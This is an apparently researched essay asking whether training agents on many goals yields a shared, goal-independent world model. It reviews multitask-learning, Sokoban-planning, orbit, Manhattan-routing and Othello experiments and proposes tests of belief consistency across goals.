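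We also have to assume that the limit on size is tight enough to matter. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each can store 16 million bits, many times more than our table of first actions needs. The post also doesn't show that training favours short programs.

### Success on untrained goals

A table also fails on goals it doesn't contain. The post *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* proves a version of this for agents in an endless series of ever larger environments, each with more goals. A finite table eventually runs out of entries, and from then on it can only repeat a default action. So an agent isn't a finite table if its total success keeps growing faster than that of every agent that always repeats one action. The same proof works if the environment stays fixed and the list of goals grows.

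The proof assumes that the agent is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. The post shows that a successful automaton must contain at least two loops, which let it give different actions for infinitely many inputs. According to the post, these loops suggest that the agent exploits some pattern, but they are far from enough to call something an agent.

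They also fall far short of a world model. Suppose the delivery robot responds to every bet about the junction by flashing its lamp, then returning to the junction and going left as many times as the goal requires. If the probability is 0.7, it wins about 30% of the bets on average across all values of *k*. Its total success keeps growing as we add longer goals, whereas a robot that only flashes its lamp never completes any. The first robot meets the standard without any information about the probability, because it needs loops only for driving.

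High success on new goals would be better evidence than growth, but how much better depends on which goals we leave out of training. If we train the robot only on even values of *k*, it can handle most of the odd ones by copying the neighbouring bets. The bet on three arrivals in a row is a harder test, because none of the trained bets has the same form. If the robot makes many bets of this kind correctly without further training, the most natural explanation is that it reuses something it learned from its earlier goals. No theorem proves this, though, and the robot could be reusing a rule for this family of bets instead of a transition function that it can use for any goal.

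## Does training on many tasks make a network reuse one representation?

Researchers can train networks on different numbers of tasks and examine their internal activity to find out whether training produces one shared estimate or a separate habit for every goal. In most of these experiments, the network's outputs don't affect its next inputs, so the experiments test whether tasks share a representation of the world's state, not of how the world responds to actions.

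### From one task to ten

Suppose we learn to tell red berries from blue ones from round berries alone. If our brain represents colour independently of shape, the same rule will work on long berries. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, call a representation *abstract* if it supports this kind of generalisation.

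Each stimulus had five hidden variables, which were scrambled into a pattern with about 190 dimensions. A network received this pattern and answered yes-or-no questions about the stimulus. Each question was whether the stimulus lay on a particular side of a random flat boundary, so the answer usually depended on several variables at once.

After training, Johnston and Fusi froze the network and fitted a linear readout to its internal activity, using stimuli from one half of the range, then tested the readout on the other half. One version of the readout answered a new yes-or-no question, and another estimated the value of a hidden variable.

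With one question, the activity collapsed onto a single line, which recorded little more than the answer. As the number of questions grew, the readouts began to work on stimuli they hadn't been fitted to. The table shows how many questions the networks needed. An *r*² of 0.8 means the readout accounts for 80% of the variation in the hidden variable.

| Kind of training | Questions needed for 90% correct on a new question | Questions needed for an *r*² of 0.8 |
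|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| One answer much more common than the other | 9 | 9 |
| Each question applies to only part of the range | 14 | 14 |
| Each example reveals the answer to only one question | 11 | 14 |

Johnston and Fusi explain this by the overlap between questions. Two questions whose boundaries lie at a small angle to each other have the same answer for most stimuli. There are only five variables, so the correct answers vary mainly along five directions, however many questions we add. Training strengthens those directions because doing so improves many answers at once. With fewer than five questions, training can strengthen only as many directions as there are questions.

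They also tried questions that don't overlap. They cut the range of each variable into two or three parts, which gives 32 or 243 compartments, and gave each compartment a random answer. Networks trained only on these questions did not develop an abstract representation of the variables. But a network trained on 15 ordinary questions kept a strongly abstract representation even when it was also trained on more than 45 random ones.

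The result also held under reinforcement learning with around ten tasks, although those networks failed to learn some of them. Johnston and Fusi expect an abstract representation only of the variables that the tasks use. If an animal's tasks involve three variables out of five, the other two may still affect its neural activity, but not in a form that the animal can easily apply to something new.

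### How boundaries fix a position

Geometry explains why enough different questions reveal the variables behind them. Suppose a machine's heat and wear are hidden, and a sensor reads each with a typical error of 0.2. Averaging four readings of each reduces the typical error to 0.1. Say the averages are 0.3 for heat and 0.2 for wear, and that every combination of heat and wear was equally likely before the readings.

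We ask the agent for the probability that heat is above 0.2. The average for heat is one typical error above 0.2, so the correct answer is 0.84. We then ask for the probability that heat plus wear is above 0.4. The two averages sum to 0.5, and the typical error of the sum is 0.14, so the correct answer is 0.76.

An observer can work backwards from 0.84 to the agent's estimate of heat, 0.3, and from 0.76 to its estimate of heat plus wear, 0.5. The agent's estimate of wear must therefore be 0.2. These estimates determine the answer to any further question about the two variables. The observer would have learned nothing about wear from a second question about heat alone.

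Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove the general result. Suppose there are *D* hidden variables and at least *D* questions, with boundaries that face in *D* independent directions. If the agent gives the correct probability *p* for each question, then each answer supplies an equation

**c** · **μ** = *b* + (σ/√*t*) Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here **μ** is the best estimate of all the variables, **c** is the direction the boundary faces, *b* is its position, σ is the typical error of one reading, and *t* is the number of readings. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of typical errors. For example, it converts 0.84 into 1. *D* independent equations determine **μ** uniquely, but extra questions help if the agent is imperfect. When its errors are independent and average zero, asking four times as many questions roughly halves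 the error in **μ**.

The theorem holds only if the readings are noisy. Without noise, the correct probabilities would all be 0 or 1, and each would show only which side of a boundary the point was on. Twenty-four lines divide a plane into at most 301 regions, so an agent with exact readings could answer 24 questions perfectly by recording only which region the point was in.

However, the formula uses only the agent's answers, so twenty-four separate networks, each answering one question, would satisfy the theorem as well as one network with a shared estimate. Like the theorem about general agents, this theorem shows that an observer can recover the information, but it doesn't show that the agent stores it only once.

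The experiments provide better evidence of sharing. Vafidis and colleagues trained *recurrent* networks, which carry their activity forward from one moment to the next. Each network received 20 noisy, scrambled readings of a point in a plane, then output which side of each of 24 lines the point was on. A linear readout fitted to three quarters of the plane located points in the remaining quarter with a median *r*² of 0.96. Noise would limit even a perfect estimator to about 0.976.

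The network's activity settled on a flat sheet of stable states that matched the plane, and the network computed all its answers from this activity. No such sheet formed in a network trained without noise. Extra noise could make up for having fewer tasks, so that three tasks worked as well as twelve. Vafidis and colleagues got similar results with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which needed only about as many tasks as hidden variables.

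### When the network knows its task in advance

These networks had to answer every question about every stimulus, whereas a goal-conditioned agent is given the question that matters and can ignore the rest. In an experiment reported in an appendix, Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on two tasks, with an input on each trial indicating which one to perform. One task was to decide which of two streams of readings was higher, and the other was to decide whether their sum was above zero.

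This network formed two separate lines of stable states instead of a shared sheet. One line presumably tracked the difference between the streams and the other their sum. The two original values could no longer be read from the network's activity. A network that performed both tasks on every trial would have needed both the sum and the difference, which together determine the two values. For a simple family of tasks in which each variable counts positively, negatively or not at all, Vafidis and colleagues calculate that a network of this kind would need 3^*D* separate lines for *D* variables, or 243 for five.

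Wentworth's theorem may explain why the tasks split, since it requires a full world model only from an agent that learns its goal after gathering its evidence. Johnston and Fusi's networks were in a similar position even when each example gave the answer to only one question, because the input did not indicate which question that would be. The split therefore seems to come from telling a network its task in advance rather than from training it on one task at a time.

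Vafidis and colleagues argue that animals might avoid the split by working on several questions in the background. A thirsty animal would act only on its estimate of where the water is, but circuits that learned to find food would keep processing the same scene. Engineers could imitate this by making an agent predict its results under goals it isn't pursuing.

Networks can share parts of their computations across tasks even when told in advance which task to do. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained one recurrent network on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. When they silenced a group of units, performance fell on a set of tasks that shared some computation. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo traced this sharing to *motifs*, recurring patterns of activity that each perform one step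 of a task. They found motifs in networks trained on 15 tasks, across a wide range of network designs.

In one task, the network received a stimulus in some direction and, after a delay, had to respond in that direction. In another, it had to respond in the opposite direction. During the delay, the network used the same ring of stable states for both tasks, and its position on the ring matched the direction of the coming response. A stimulus at 90° in the first task therefore led to the same state as a stimulus at 270° in the second. The network reused one form of memory, but it stored the coming response, not the stimulus, so an observer would need to know the task to work out what the stimulus had been.

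For other tasks, which required only the category of a direction, the network stored the category but not the direction itself. So although it used one set of motifs for many tasks, it kept different information about the same stimulus depending on its goal.

Driscoll and colleagues found that networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so sharing is not confined to networks with limited capacity. This counts against the worry that a large network will learn a separate habit for every goal. It doesn't rule it out, because some pairs of tasks in the 15-task networks shared nothing, such as responding immediately toward a stimulus and responding after a delay in the opposite direction.

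Keeping tasks separate can protect them from *interference*, where activity or learning that helps with one task disrupts another. Driscoll and colleagues think that to perform well, a network must put conflicting motifs in perpendicular directions of activity, so that a change along one direction doesn't affect the other. *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* describes a stronger separation in a model by Musslick and Cohen, where units that represent the current task inhibit hidden units irrelevant to it.

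Some evidence of shared representations also comes from animals. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks. The same patterns of neural activity carried the relevant information in several tasks, and the monkeys' brains used those patterns differently in each task.

### A map of 5,075 cities

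Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, varied the number of tasks while keeping the same world, the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Park trained small transformers on up to seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or the area of the triangle between three. The training data contained only code numbers for the cities and the correct answers, not the coordinates.

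A linear probe could usually recover the cities' coordinates even from a network trained on one task. But the internal arrangement of the cities varied greatly between tasks, and between runs on the same task. Park compared the arrangements with a similarity score that ignores rotation and has a maximum of 1. Networks trained on two tasks were much more alike than networks trained on one, even when they had no task in common. In most of the layers examined, the average score levelled off at about 0.85 with two or three tasks.

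The single-task networks were already accurate at their own tasks, so the greater similarity doesn't just reflect better performance. The exception was judging whether two line segments cross. No network learned this task when trained on it alone, but networks did learn it when it was paired with any other task. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of activity formed a recognisable world map that could be seen without a probe.

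Park relates this to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that different neural networks are representing data in increasingly similar ways. One proposed cause is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, just as each new client narrowed the models the delivery robot could use.

Each query in Park's data named its task, so these networks also received their goal in advance. They may have used one map across tasks because they had to store the cities' locations in their weights, where every task could use them. Vafidis and colleagues' network did not use one sheet across tasks, perhaps because new readings arrived on every trial and the network could process them differently for each task. This explanation is a guess, since the two experiments also differed in architecture and number of tasks.

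Park then tested whether new cities could be added to the shared map. He placed 100 imaginary cities, which he called Atlantis, in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task network further on 100,000 examples of one task that included them. He mixed in old data and a few examples of the other tasks. If the network used one map for every task, learning the new cities' locations through one task should have helped with all the others.

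Learning about Atlantis through angles improved the network's answers about it on every task, while learning through distances improved only its answers about distances. Park also tried all 21 pairs of tasks, and pairs that included distance often did worse than the better of the two tasks alone. A probe fitted to ordinary cities made errors nearly ten times as large on Atlantis when the further training included distance. A network that had Atlantis in its original training placed those cities as accurately as any others, so the mid-ocean location wasn't the cause.

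This weakens one of the main reasons for wanting a shared model, which is that an agent could learn a fact under one goal and use it under all the others. Park's network had what looked like a shared map, yet it could still learn a new fact in a form that only one task could use. Park attributes this to gradient descent, which can put new information outside the shared map even when the network relies on that map for its answers. The evidence comes only from small networks of one type, and only the distance task behaved this way.

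### Building the separation in

Instead of hoping that training will separate facts from goals, engineers can design an agent that keeps them apart. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) assumes that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of some measurable *features* of that step. The goal sets the weights, **w**. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following policy π is

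*Q*^π(*s*, *a*) = **ψ**^π(*s*, *a*) · **w**.

The *successor features*, **ψ**, are the total amounts of each feature the agent can expect, with later steps counting for less. To get the value, we multiply each total by its weight and add the results. Successor features extend a method that Peter Dayan published in 1993.

For the delivery robot at its original junction, the features could be arriving at the north depot and arriving at the south depot. The successor features are then (0.8, 0.1) for going left and (0.2, 0.5) for going right. The first client's weights are (10, 10), which gives values of 9 for going left and 7 for going right. The second client's weights are (0, 10), which gives 1 and 5. The robot can serve the second client immediately, because only the weights have changed.

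The method works only for goals that depend on the chosen features. It also assumes that the environment works the same way for every task, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes. If the north depot floods, the robot may have to relearn its successor features.

Successor features also depend on the policy, as *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains. Suppose a road leads from the north depot to a market, but the old policy never takes it. Even if visiting the market is one of the features, that feature's total for going left is zero, so the method gives the robot no reason to go left for a client at the market. A later version stores successor features for several policies and picks the best action among them, but that doesn't help if none of the policies visits the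 market.

*Forward-backward representations* don't need hand-picked features. They predict how often the agent will visit each future state *s*⁺, again with later visits counting for less. In the version that *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, the prediction is

*F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s*⁺),

where *B* gives each state a short list of numbers, and *z* is a list of the same length that represents the goal. To turn a new reward into *z*, the agent averages *B* over the states in its data, weighting each state by its reward. It then takes the action with the largest *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*.

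*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) restates a theorem by Touati and Ollivier. If the predictions are exact for every *z*, and each policy is optimal for the reward its *z* represents, the agent has an optimal policy for every bounded reward and needs no further training when it receives a new goal.

In practice the predictions are approximate, partly because the lists are short. Even the two depots require two numbers each. With one number each, the ratio between the depots' predicted visits would be the same whichever way the robot went, but the true ratio is 8 to 1 after going left and 2 to 5 after going right. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) examines when exact representations can exist and proposes a simpler variant of the method. It reports that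 the variant's errors were 100,000 times smaller than the original's, and that its average performance on new goals, without further training, was 24% better.

When the list of features is short, the choice of features also depends on the goals. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues that designers who know which tasks are likely should choose features for those tasks, and that there is no reason to expect forward-backward features to be the best ones. The agent's data matters too. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods of this kind performed worse when researchers trained them on small datasets with little variety.

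The separation is also incomplete. *B* is the same for every goal, but *F* takes *z* as an input because the states an agent will visit depend on its goal. These methods separate an agent's rewards from the expected consequences of its policies, but they don't give it a single transition function that it can use for any goal.

### Does training converge on a world model anyway?

In 2022, Thane Ruthenis argued in *Convergence Towards World-Models* that training tends to produce world models even without any special design. His argument starts from the fact that a system in training lacks information about which features of the world its score depends on. It doesn't require the system to be trained on several goals.

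The system begins with simple rules that link observations to actions. It learns from its score which rules work, and so learns something about how its actions affect the world. If its score depends on things several causal steps away from its actions, it has to account for more of the intermediate causes. Rules based on raw observations then become inadequate, while a model of the hidden causes makes many better rules possible. Ruthenis concludes that the system will tend to learn as much as it can about the world in order to find out what it is being scored on.

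The argument shows why a broad model would be useful, but usefulness isn't enough for training to build one. Ruthenis assumes that the system has a working method of *credit assignment*, which is identifying the parts of its behaviour that led to a good score. Gradient descent credits changes that improve the score now, but not knowledge that might become useful later. Johnston and Fusi's networks also started without information about what their score depended on, and when trained on only one question, they discarded almost everything except the answer. This only partly tests the argument, because their score depended directly on the answer rather than on a long chain of causes.

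Ruthenis also expects a shared planning procedure, arguing that copying it for every rule would waste memory. Driscoll and colleagues' large networks suggest that sharing can occur even when capacity is not scarce. But the two separate lines in Vafidis and colleagues' network show that sharing can fail to occur in a small network with only two tasks.

He raises a more serious problem himself. Rules and the world model develop together, so a rule that tracks a good proxy for the score may become dominant before the model is complete. Suppose a repair agent learns early on to repair whatever rattles. By the time it can estimate the probability of a fault properly, the old rule already earns most of the available reward, so training does little to replace it.

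More goals would help here if they separated the proxy from what it stands for. A contract that pays for finding machines that rattle but have no fault would penalise an agent that treats every rattle as a fault. A hundred more contracts for repairing machines in which rattles and faults nearly always occur together would mostly reinforce that rule.

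## Do today's AI agents carry one world model from goal to goal?

Researchers have found knowledge of how the world works inside large trained networks, but no published experiment seems to settle whether an agent reuses that knowledge when only its goal changes. Most studies measure how accurate and consistent the world model is in a network with a single job, such as solving puzzles or predicting routes. Several of these networks do their job almost perfectly without a consistent world model.

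### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. Planning helps because one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent called DRC, which learned from 250 million moves on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. DRC plays Sokoban better than MuZero, even though only MuZero has an explicit world model to plan with.

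DRC has three layers, and each stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on these numbers. One kind predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square and from which direction, and the other predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. These probes did much better than probes trained on the board itself, so the agent had evidently computed much of what they predicted.

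The decoded predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandons a blocked path for a longer one. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent used the time to improve a plan.

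A probe can find information that an agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the numbers inside the agent's network. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right first step to the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of a similar size.

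| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute the agent | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Reroute a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the plans guide the agent's actions. It also shows that reinforcement learning can produce planning without training on text. Training on a single goal was enough, although the walls and boxes were in different places in each level. The agent even planned in levels where walls appeared and disappeared, which did not happen in training.

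But these plans aren't a goal-independent world model. "This box will leave this square to the right" combines a fact about how pushes work with a decision about where the box should go. The agent must have some information about pushes to make such plans, but the probes didn't isolate it. DRC also has only one goal. If we wanted it to line the boxes up against a wall instead, it might reuse what it had learned about pushing, or it might have to learn from scratch.

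### Orbits without gravity

A network with a general world model should be able to use it for new purposes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They train a network on one task, give it a few examples of a new task that depends on the same underlying state, and look at what it predicts for other cases. If the network has learned the state, it should treat situations alike when their states are alike. They call the test an *inductive bias probe* because it examines the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when evidence is limited.

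Vafa and colleagues' main example comes from astronomy. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his laws can also be used to answer many other questions. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an *r*² above 0.9999. They then trained copies of it on 100 small tasks, each using a simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The copies often produced similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in very similar states.

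They also trained the network further to predict the strength of gravity, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. Three of the formulas left out the distance between the two bodies. The task was feasible, because a simple method that used the true state and copied the nearest known examples led to Newton's law every time.

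A smaller experiment tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the other 440. Most of the results were poor. However, the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models may have failed to recognise a law they could have stated if asked.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the design of the orbit network explained much of its failure. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code, so the network had to learn which positions were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe could recover coordinates from the codes with an *r*² of 0.86. A network can't calculate gravity reliably without accurate distances.

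Liu and colleagues gave a new network the coordinates directly. They also added noise to past positions during training, which kept small errors from building up into large ones. The network predicted orbits well, but what it represented depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an *r*² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

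So a network that fails a test for Newton's laws may still have a coherent model of a different kind. The networks that saw more positions also made better predictions, so training for accurate prediction did not favor Newton's model. A task that needed the force directly might have favored it, just as the delivery robot's second client made it useful for the robot to tell the depots apart.

The reply doesn't show that the redesigned networks would pass the original test, because it used linear probes and a simpler set of orbits. A probe can recover a force that the network wouldn't use in a new task. Neither group varied the number of goals, and the network's model changed because it received its data in a different form.

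### Routes without a map

An earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested whether networks treat the same situation consistently within a single task. It first shows that legal moves can be poor evidence of understanding. Its example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

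They therefore propose two stricter tests. The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network identifies which continuations are possible from one state but not the other.

They applied these tests to transformers that had learned to give directions in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example named a starting point and a destination, followed by a list of turns such as "north" and "east". One set used the shortest routes. Another used the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, to imitate traffic. The third used random wandering.

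In the table, the compression column shows how often the network treated two histories alike, and the distinction column shows the share of telling continuations it got right. The last two columns show the share of trips that stayed on real streets and reached the destination when random legal turns replaced some of the network's choices.

| Training routes | Probe finds the location | Compression | Distinction | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced |
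|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, but a few forced detours made most of its trips fail. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the directions from the network trained on random routes. Some of its streets ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct directions, with random errors added at the same rate as the network's, was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes weren't just random.

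These networks are goal-conditioned, since the destination is part of the input. They learned by imitation rather than from reward, but the results are still a reason for caution, because training on a great many destinations didn't give the networks a consistent map. When the experimenters drew the start and destination of each trip uniformly from the whole map, the share of valid routes fell from above 95% to between 65% and 80%. These results don't contradict the theorem about general agents, because it covers only agents that succeed at a much wider range of goals.

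Random wandering helped much more, probably because the data included what could follow an odd turn. That set was also the largest, with 91 million examples against 2.9 million for the shortest routes. But the set with traffic had 31 million examples and was used to train an equally large network, which did no better than the one trained on the shortest routes. So the variety of behaviour in the data seems to have mattered more than the amount.

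The compression test is severe because it samples 30 continuations for each pair of histories and counts a single mismatch as a failure. If mismatches were independent, a score of 50% would mean that the network's outputs matched on about 98% of continuations, and a score of 10% would mean about 93%. The low scores therefore don't show that the networks had no map, but the detours show that the inconsistencies had practical consequences.

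Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement. Another test used pairs of clue sets that left the same arrangements possible. To pass, a model had to accept or reject each of five further clues consistently after both sets. GPT-4 passed in only 21% of cases, which would correspond to about 73% agreement on each further clue if mismatches were independent. A version of Qwen 1.5 scored highest, at 53%. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

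### What later tests changed about Othello

The best-known evidence for world models in sequence predictors came from experiments with the board game Othello. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. The networks almost always predicted legal moves, and probes could read the state of the board from the networks' internal activity, although the training data never included the board.

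In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two of Li's networks, which had looked about equally good. The one trained on computer-generated games scored 98% for compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0%. When the team replaced a tenth of the networks' moves with random legal ones, the first network still produced a fully legal game 97% of the time and the second only 5%. Championship players try to win, so their games contain few examples of what happens after a strange move. The computer-generated games cover more of what the rules allow.

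In the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested whether new Othello networks would use the board for other purposes. They attached arbitrary yes-or-no labels to boards and trained the networks on 100 examples at a time. The networks tended to give the same answer for different boards that allowed the same next moves. When trained to output the board itself, the networks often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This suggests they had kept the distinctions between boards that mattered for the next move and blurred others.

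Yet their earlier training did help with new questions. A transformer that had learned to predict moves identified which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. So the networks learned a good deal that they could reuse, but not a full and consistent representation of the board. Across several kinds of network, those that did better on the inductive bias probe also did better on the new questions.

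### One machine, two employers

The procedures for extracting a world model from an agent's choices should also work on language-model agents, but little or no published work seems to have applied them there. There also seem to be few or no published experiments that change only the agent's goal and check whether its implied beliefs stay the same. A simple version of that experiment would not be hard to run, because it needs only the agent's answers.

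The rattling machine from earlier is faulty with probability 0.64. We could show an agent the factory's records and then offer it the nine repair contracts. In separate conversations, we could show it the same records but ask it to decide, on behalf of someone who sells used machines, whether to certify the machine as sound. A correct certificate gains *g* and a wrong one loses *l*, so the agent should certify if the probability of a fault is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). With *g* + *l* = 10 and *g* running from 1 to 9, there are again nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

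An agent with the right belief repairs at thresholds up to 0.6 and certifies at thresholds from 0.7 upward. Both sets of choices imply a belief between 0.6 and 0.7. Suppose another agent repairs at thresholds up to 0.7 and certifies from 0.5 upward. When repairing, it acts as if the probability were between 0.7 and 0.8, but when selling, it acts as if the probability were between 0.4 and 0.5, so no single belief explains both sets of choices.

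The agent might just dislike signing certificates, though, or misjudge the stakes. To check this, we could repeat the choices with machines whose fault probability we tell the agent. If its thresholds are wrong there too, the problem is in how it values the outcomes. We would also need to vary the wording and the order of the options, and repeat each question to measure how much the answers vary when the goal stays the same.

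We could use the bets on the delivery robot's arrivals to extend this test to beliefs about the results of actions. The procedure for robust agents also suits language models, because we can tell them how conditions have changed, for example that the owner has replaced a third of the machines.

Agreement wouldn't show that the agent stores its belief only once, since two separate, well-tuned habits would also agree. To look for a shared belief, we could train the agent on a new fact under one employer and see whether it uses that fact under the other, as in Park's experiment with Atlantis. With access to the network, we could change the agent's internal estimate directly, as Bush and colleagues did with plans, and check whether its choices shift under both employers.

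### Knowledge that comes from prediction

Even consistent beliefs wouldn't show that varied goals had produced them, because most current agents are built on networks that learned to predict text, and sometimes images or video, before any training on tasks. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains how predicting text can teach a network about the world. Text describes events, actions and their consequences. Take the sentence "The valve was stuck, so she replaced it, and the pump started." To predict "replaced", a network has to learn what people do in such a situation, and to predict "started", it has to learn what happens when they do it.

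Prediction also has an advantage as a source of goal-neutral knowledge, because the penalty for a wrong prediction doesn't depend on the agent's goal. But the Manhattan and Othello networks learned only by prediction, and several of them were inconsistent. Predictions can also reflect the goals of whoever produced the data. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose model learns to accelerate because the next car moves, when the real cause is a green light.

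Suppose a road to the left is clear on 80% of days, and local drivers, who know its condition, take it only then. A network that learns from their trips, without data on the road's condition, will predict that going left always works. If the drivers chose at random half the time, 92% of their left turns would succeed. If they always chose at random, 80% would succeed, which is the correct figure for a newcomer who doesn't know the road's condition.

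In three simulated tasks that required several agents to coordinate, Ghosh found that adding more randomness to expert agents' actions helped a model trained on their behaviour capture more accurately how the environment worked. This is consistent with the advantage of random routes in Manhattan. *From Word to World* (2025) also links how robustly language models simulate text environments to broad coverage of behaviour and exposure to diverse environments.

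Some developers now deliberately train agents on prediction of this kind. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to simulate agents' environments, uses it either as a separate simulator or as the basis for the agent itself, and reports that both uses improve agents. If an agent built this way had accurate beliefs that didn't depend on its goal, the prediction training would be a more likely explanation than the number of goals it had practised.

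To separate the two explanations, we could train four groups of agents in the same simulated world. Half the agents would start from a network that had learned to predict text, and half from random weights. Within each half, some would train on one goal and others on many. We would choose the world's transition probabilities at random, so that no text could have described them. If training on many goals is the explanation, it should make the agents' beliefs more accurate and consistent even when they started from random weights. If earlier training on prediction is the explanation, agents that started from the text network should have accurate and consistent beliefs even when trained on one goal.

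An agent with many goals also visits more of its world, and that wider experience alone could improve its beliefs. Every group should therefore learn from the same recorded experience, with only the rewards differing. A fifth group could learn to predict that experience without any rewards. If it answered questions about the world as accurately and consistently as the agents with many goals, the goals would have added nothing beyond what agents can learn from prediction.

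This comparison is practical in a world as small as Sokoban. It would be much harder with agents that use computers or write software, because an agent that started from random weights would probably never complete enough tasks to learn from them. For those agents, researchers could start from one text-trained network, train some copies on one goal and others on many, and compare each copy's consistency before and after that training. This would show what varied goals add to the knowledge already in the network, but not whether they could produce that knowledge in an untrained one.

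## Which beliefs can varied training leave distorted by goals?

Training on many goals corrects a false belief only if the belief lowers the agent's reward under at least one of them. It therefore has little effect on beliefs about very rare events, or about things that no goal depends on. It can also leave errors in beliefs that matter to every goal, if the goals share a feature that hides the error.

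### A factor that every goal shares

Suppose the repair agent trains on many contracts, but a bug in the scoring program multiplies the gain from every useful repair by four. The contracts still state the stakes as *b* and *c*. To earn the most reward, the agent should now repair a machine when

*p*/(1 − *p*) × 4 × *b*/*c* > 1.

If the true probability of a fault is 0.2, the odds are 1/4, which cancels the factor of 4, so the agent should repair whenever *b* is greater than *c*. It could do this either by believing the probability is 0.2 and valuing useful repairs at four times what the contract states, or by believing it is 0.5 and using the contract's values. Both agents make the same choice for any *b*/*c*, so training on more contracts does not favour the true belief. An observer who assumed that both agents used the contract's values would conclude that both believe 0.5.

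One false fault rate can produce this error for every machine in a factory. In the original factory, one machine in ten is faulty. If an agent puts the fault rate at 4/13, or about 0.31, and otherwise reasons correctly, its odds of a fault are four times too high for both rattling and quiet machines. It earns full reward even though its world model is wrong about how common faults are.

A separately scored forecast would expose the error. Suppose the agent also states a probability of a fault for each machine, and is penalized by the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is 0.2, a forecast of 0.2 has an average penalty of 0.16, and a forecast of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.25. This works only if the bug does not affect the forecast's score. If the program also counts forecast errors on faulty machines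 four times, the best forecast is 0.5, so the scoring teaches the same distortion.

Another solution is to vary the multiplier. Suppose half the contracts use a multiplier of 1, and the agent knows which ones. An agent that believes 0.5 and trusts the stated stakes now makes needless repairs at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4, losing an average of 1 and 2 respectively. If the agent doesn't know which multiplier applies, it does best to act on the average, 2.5. It then acts as if it believed about 0.38 and trusted the stated stakes, so the distortion shrinks but remains.

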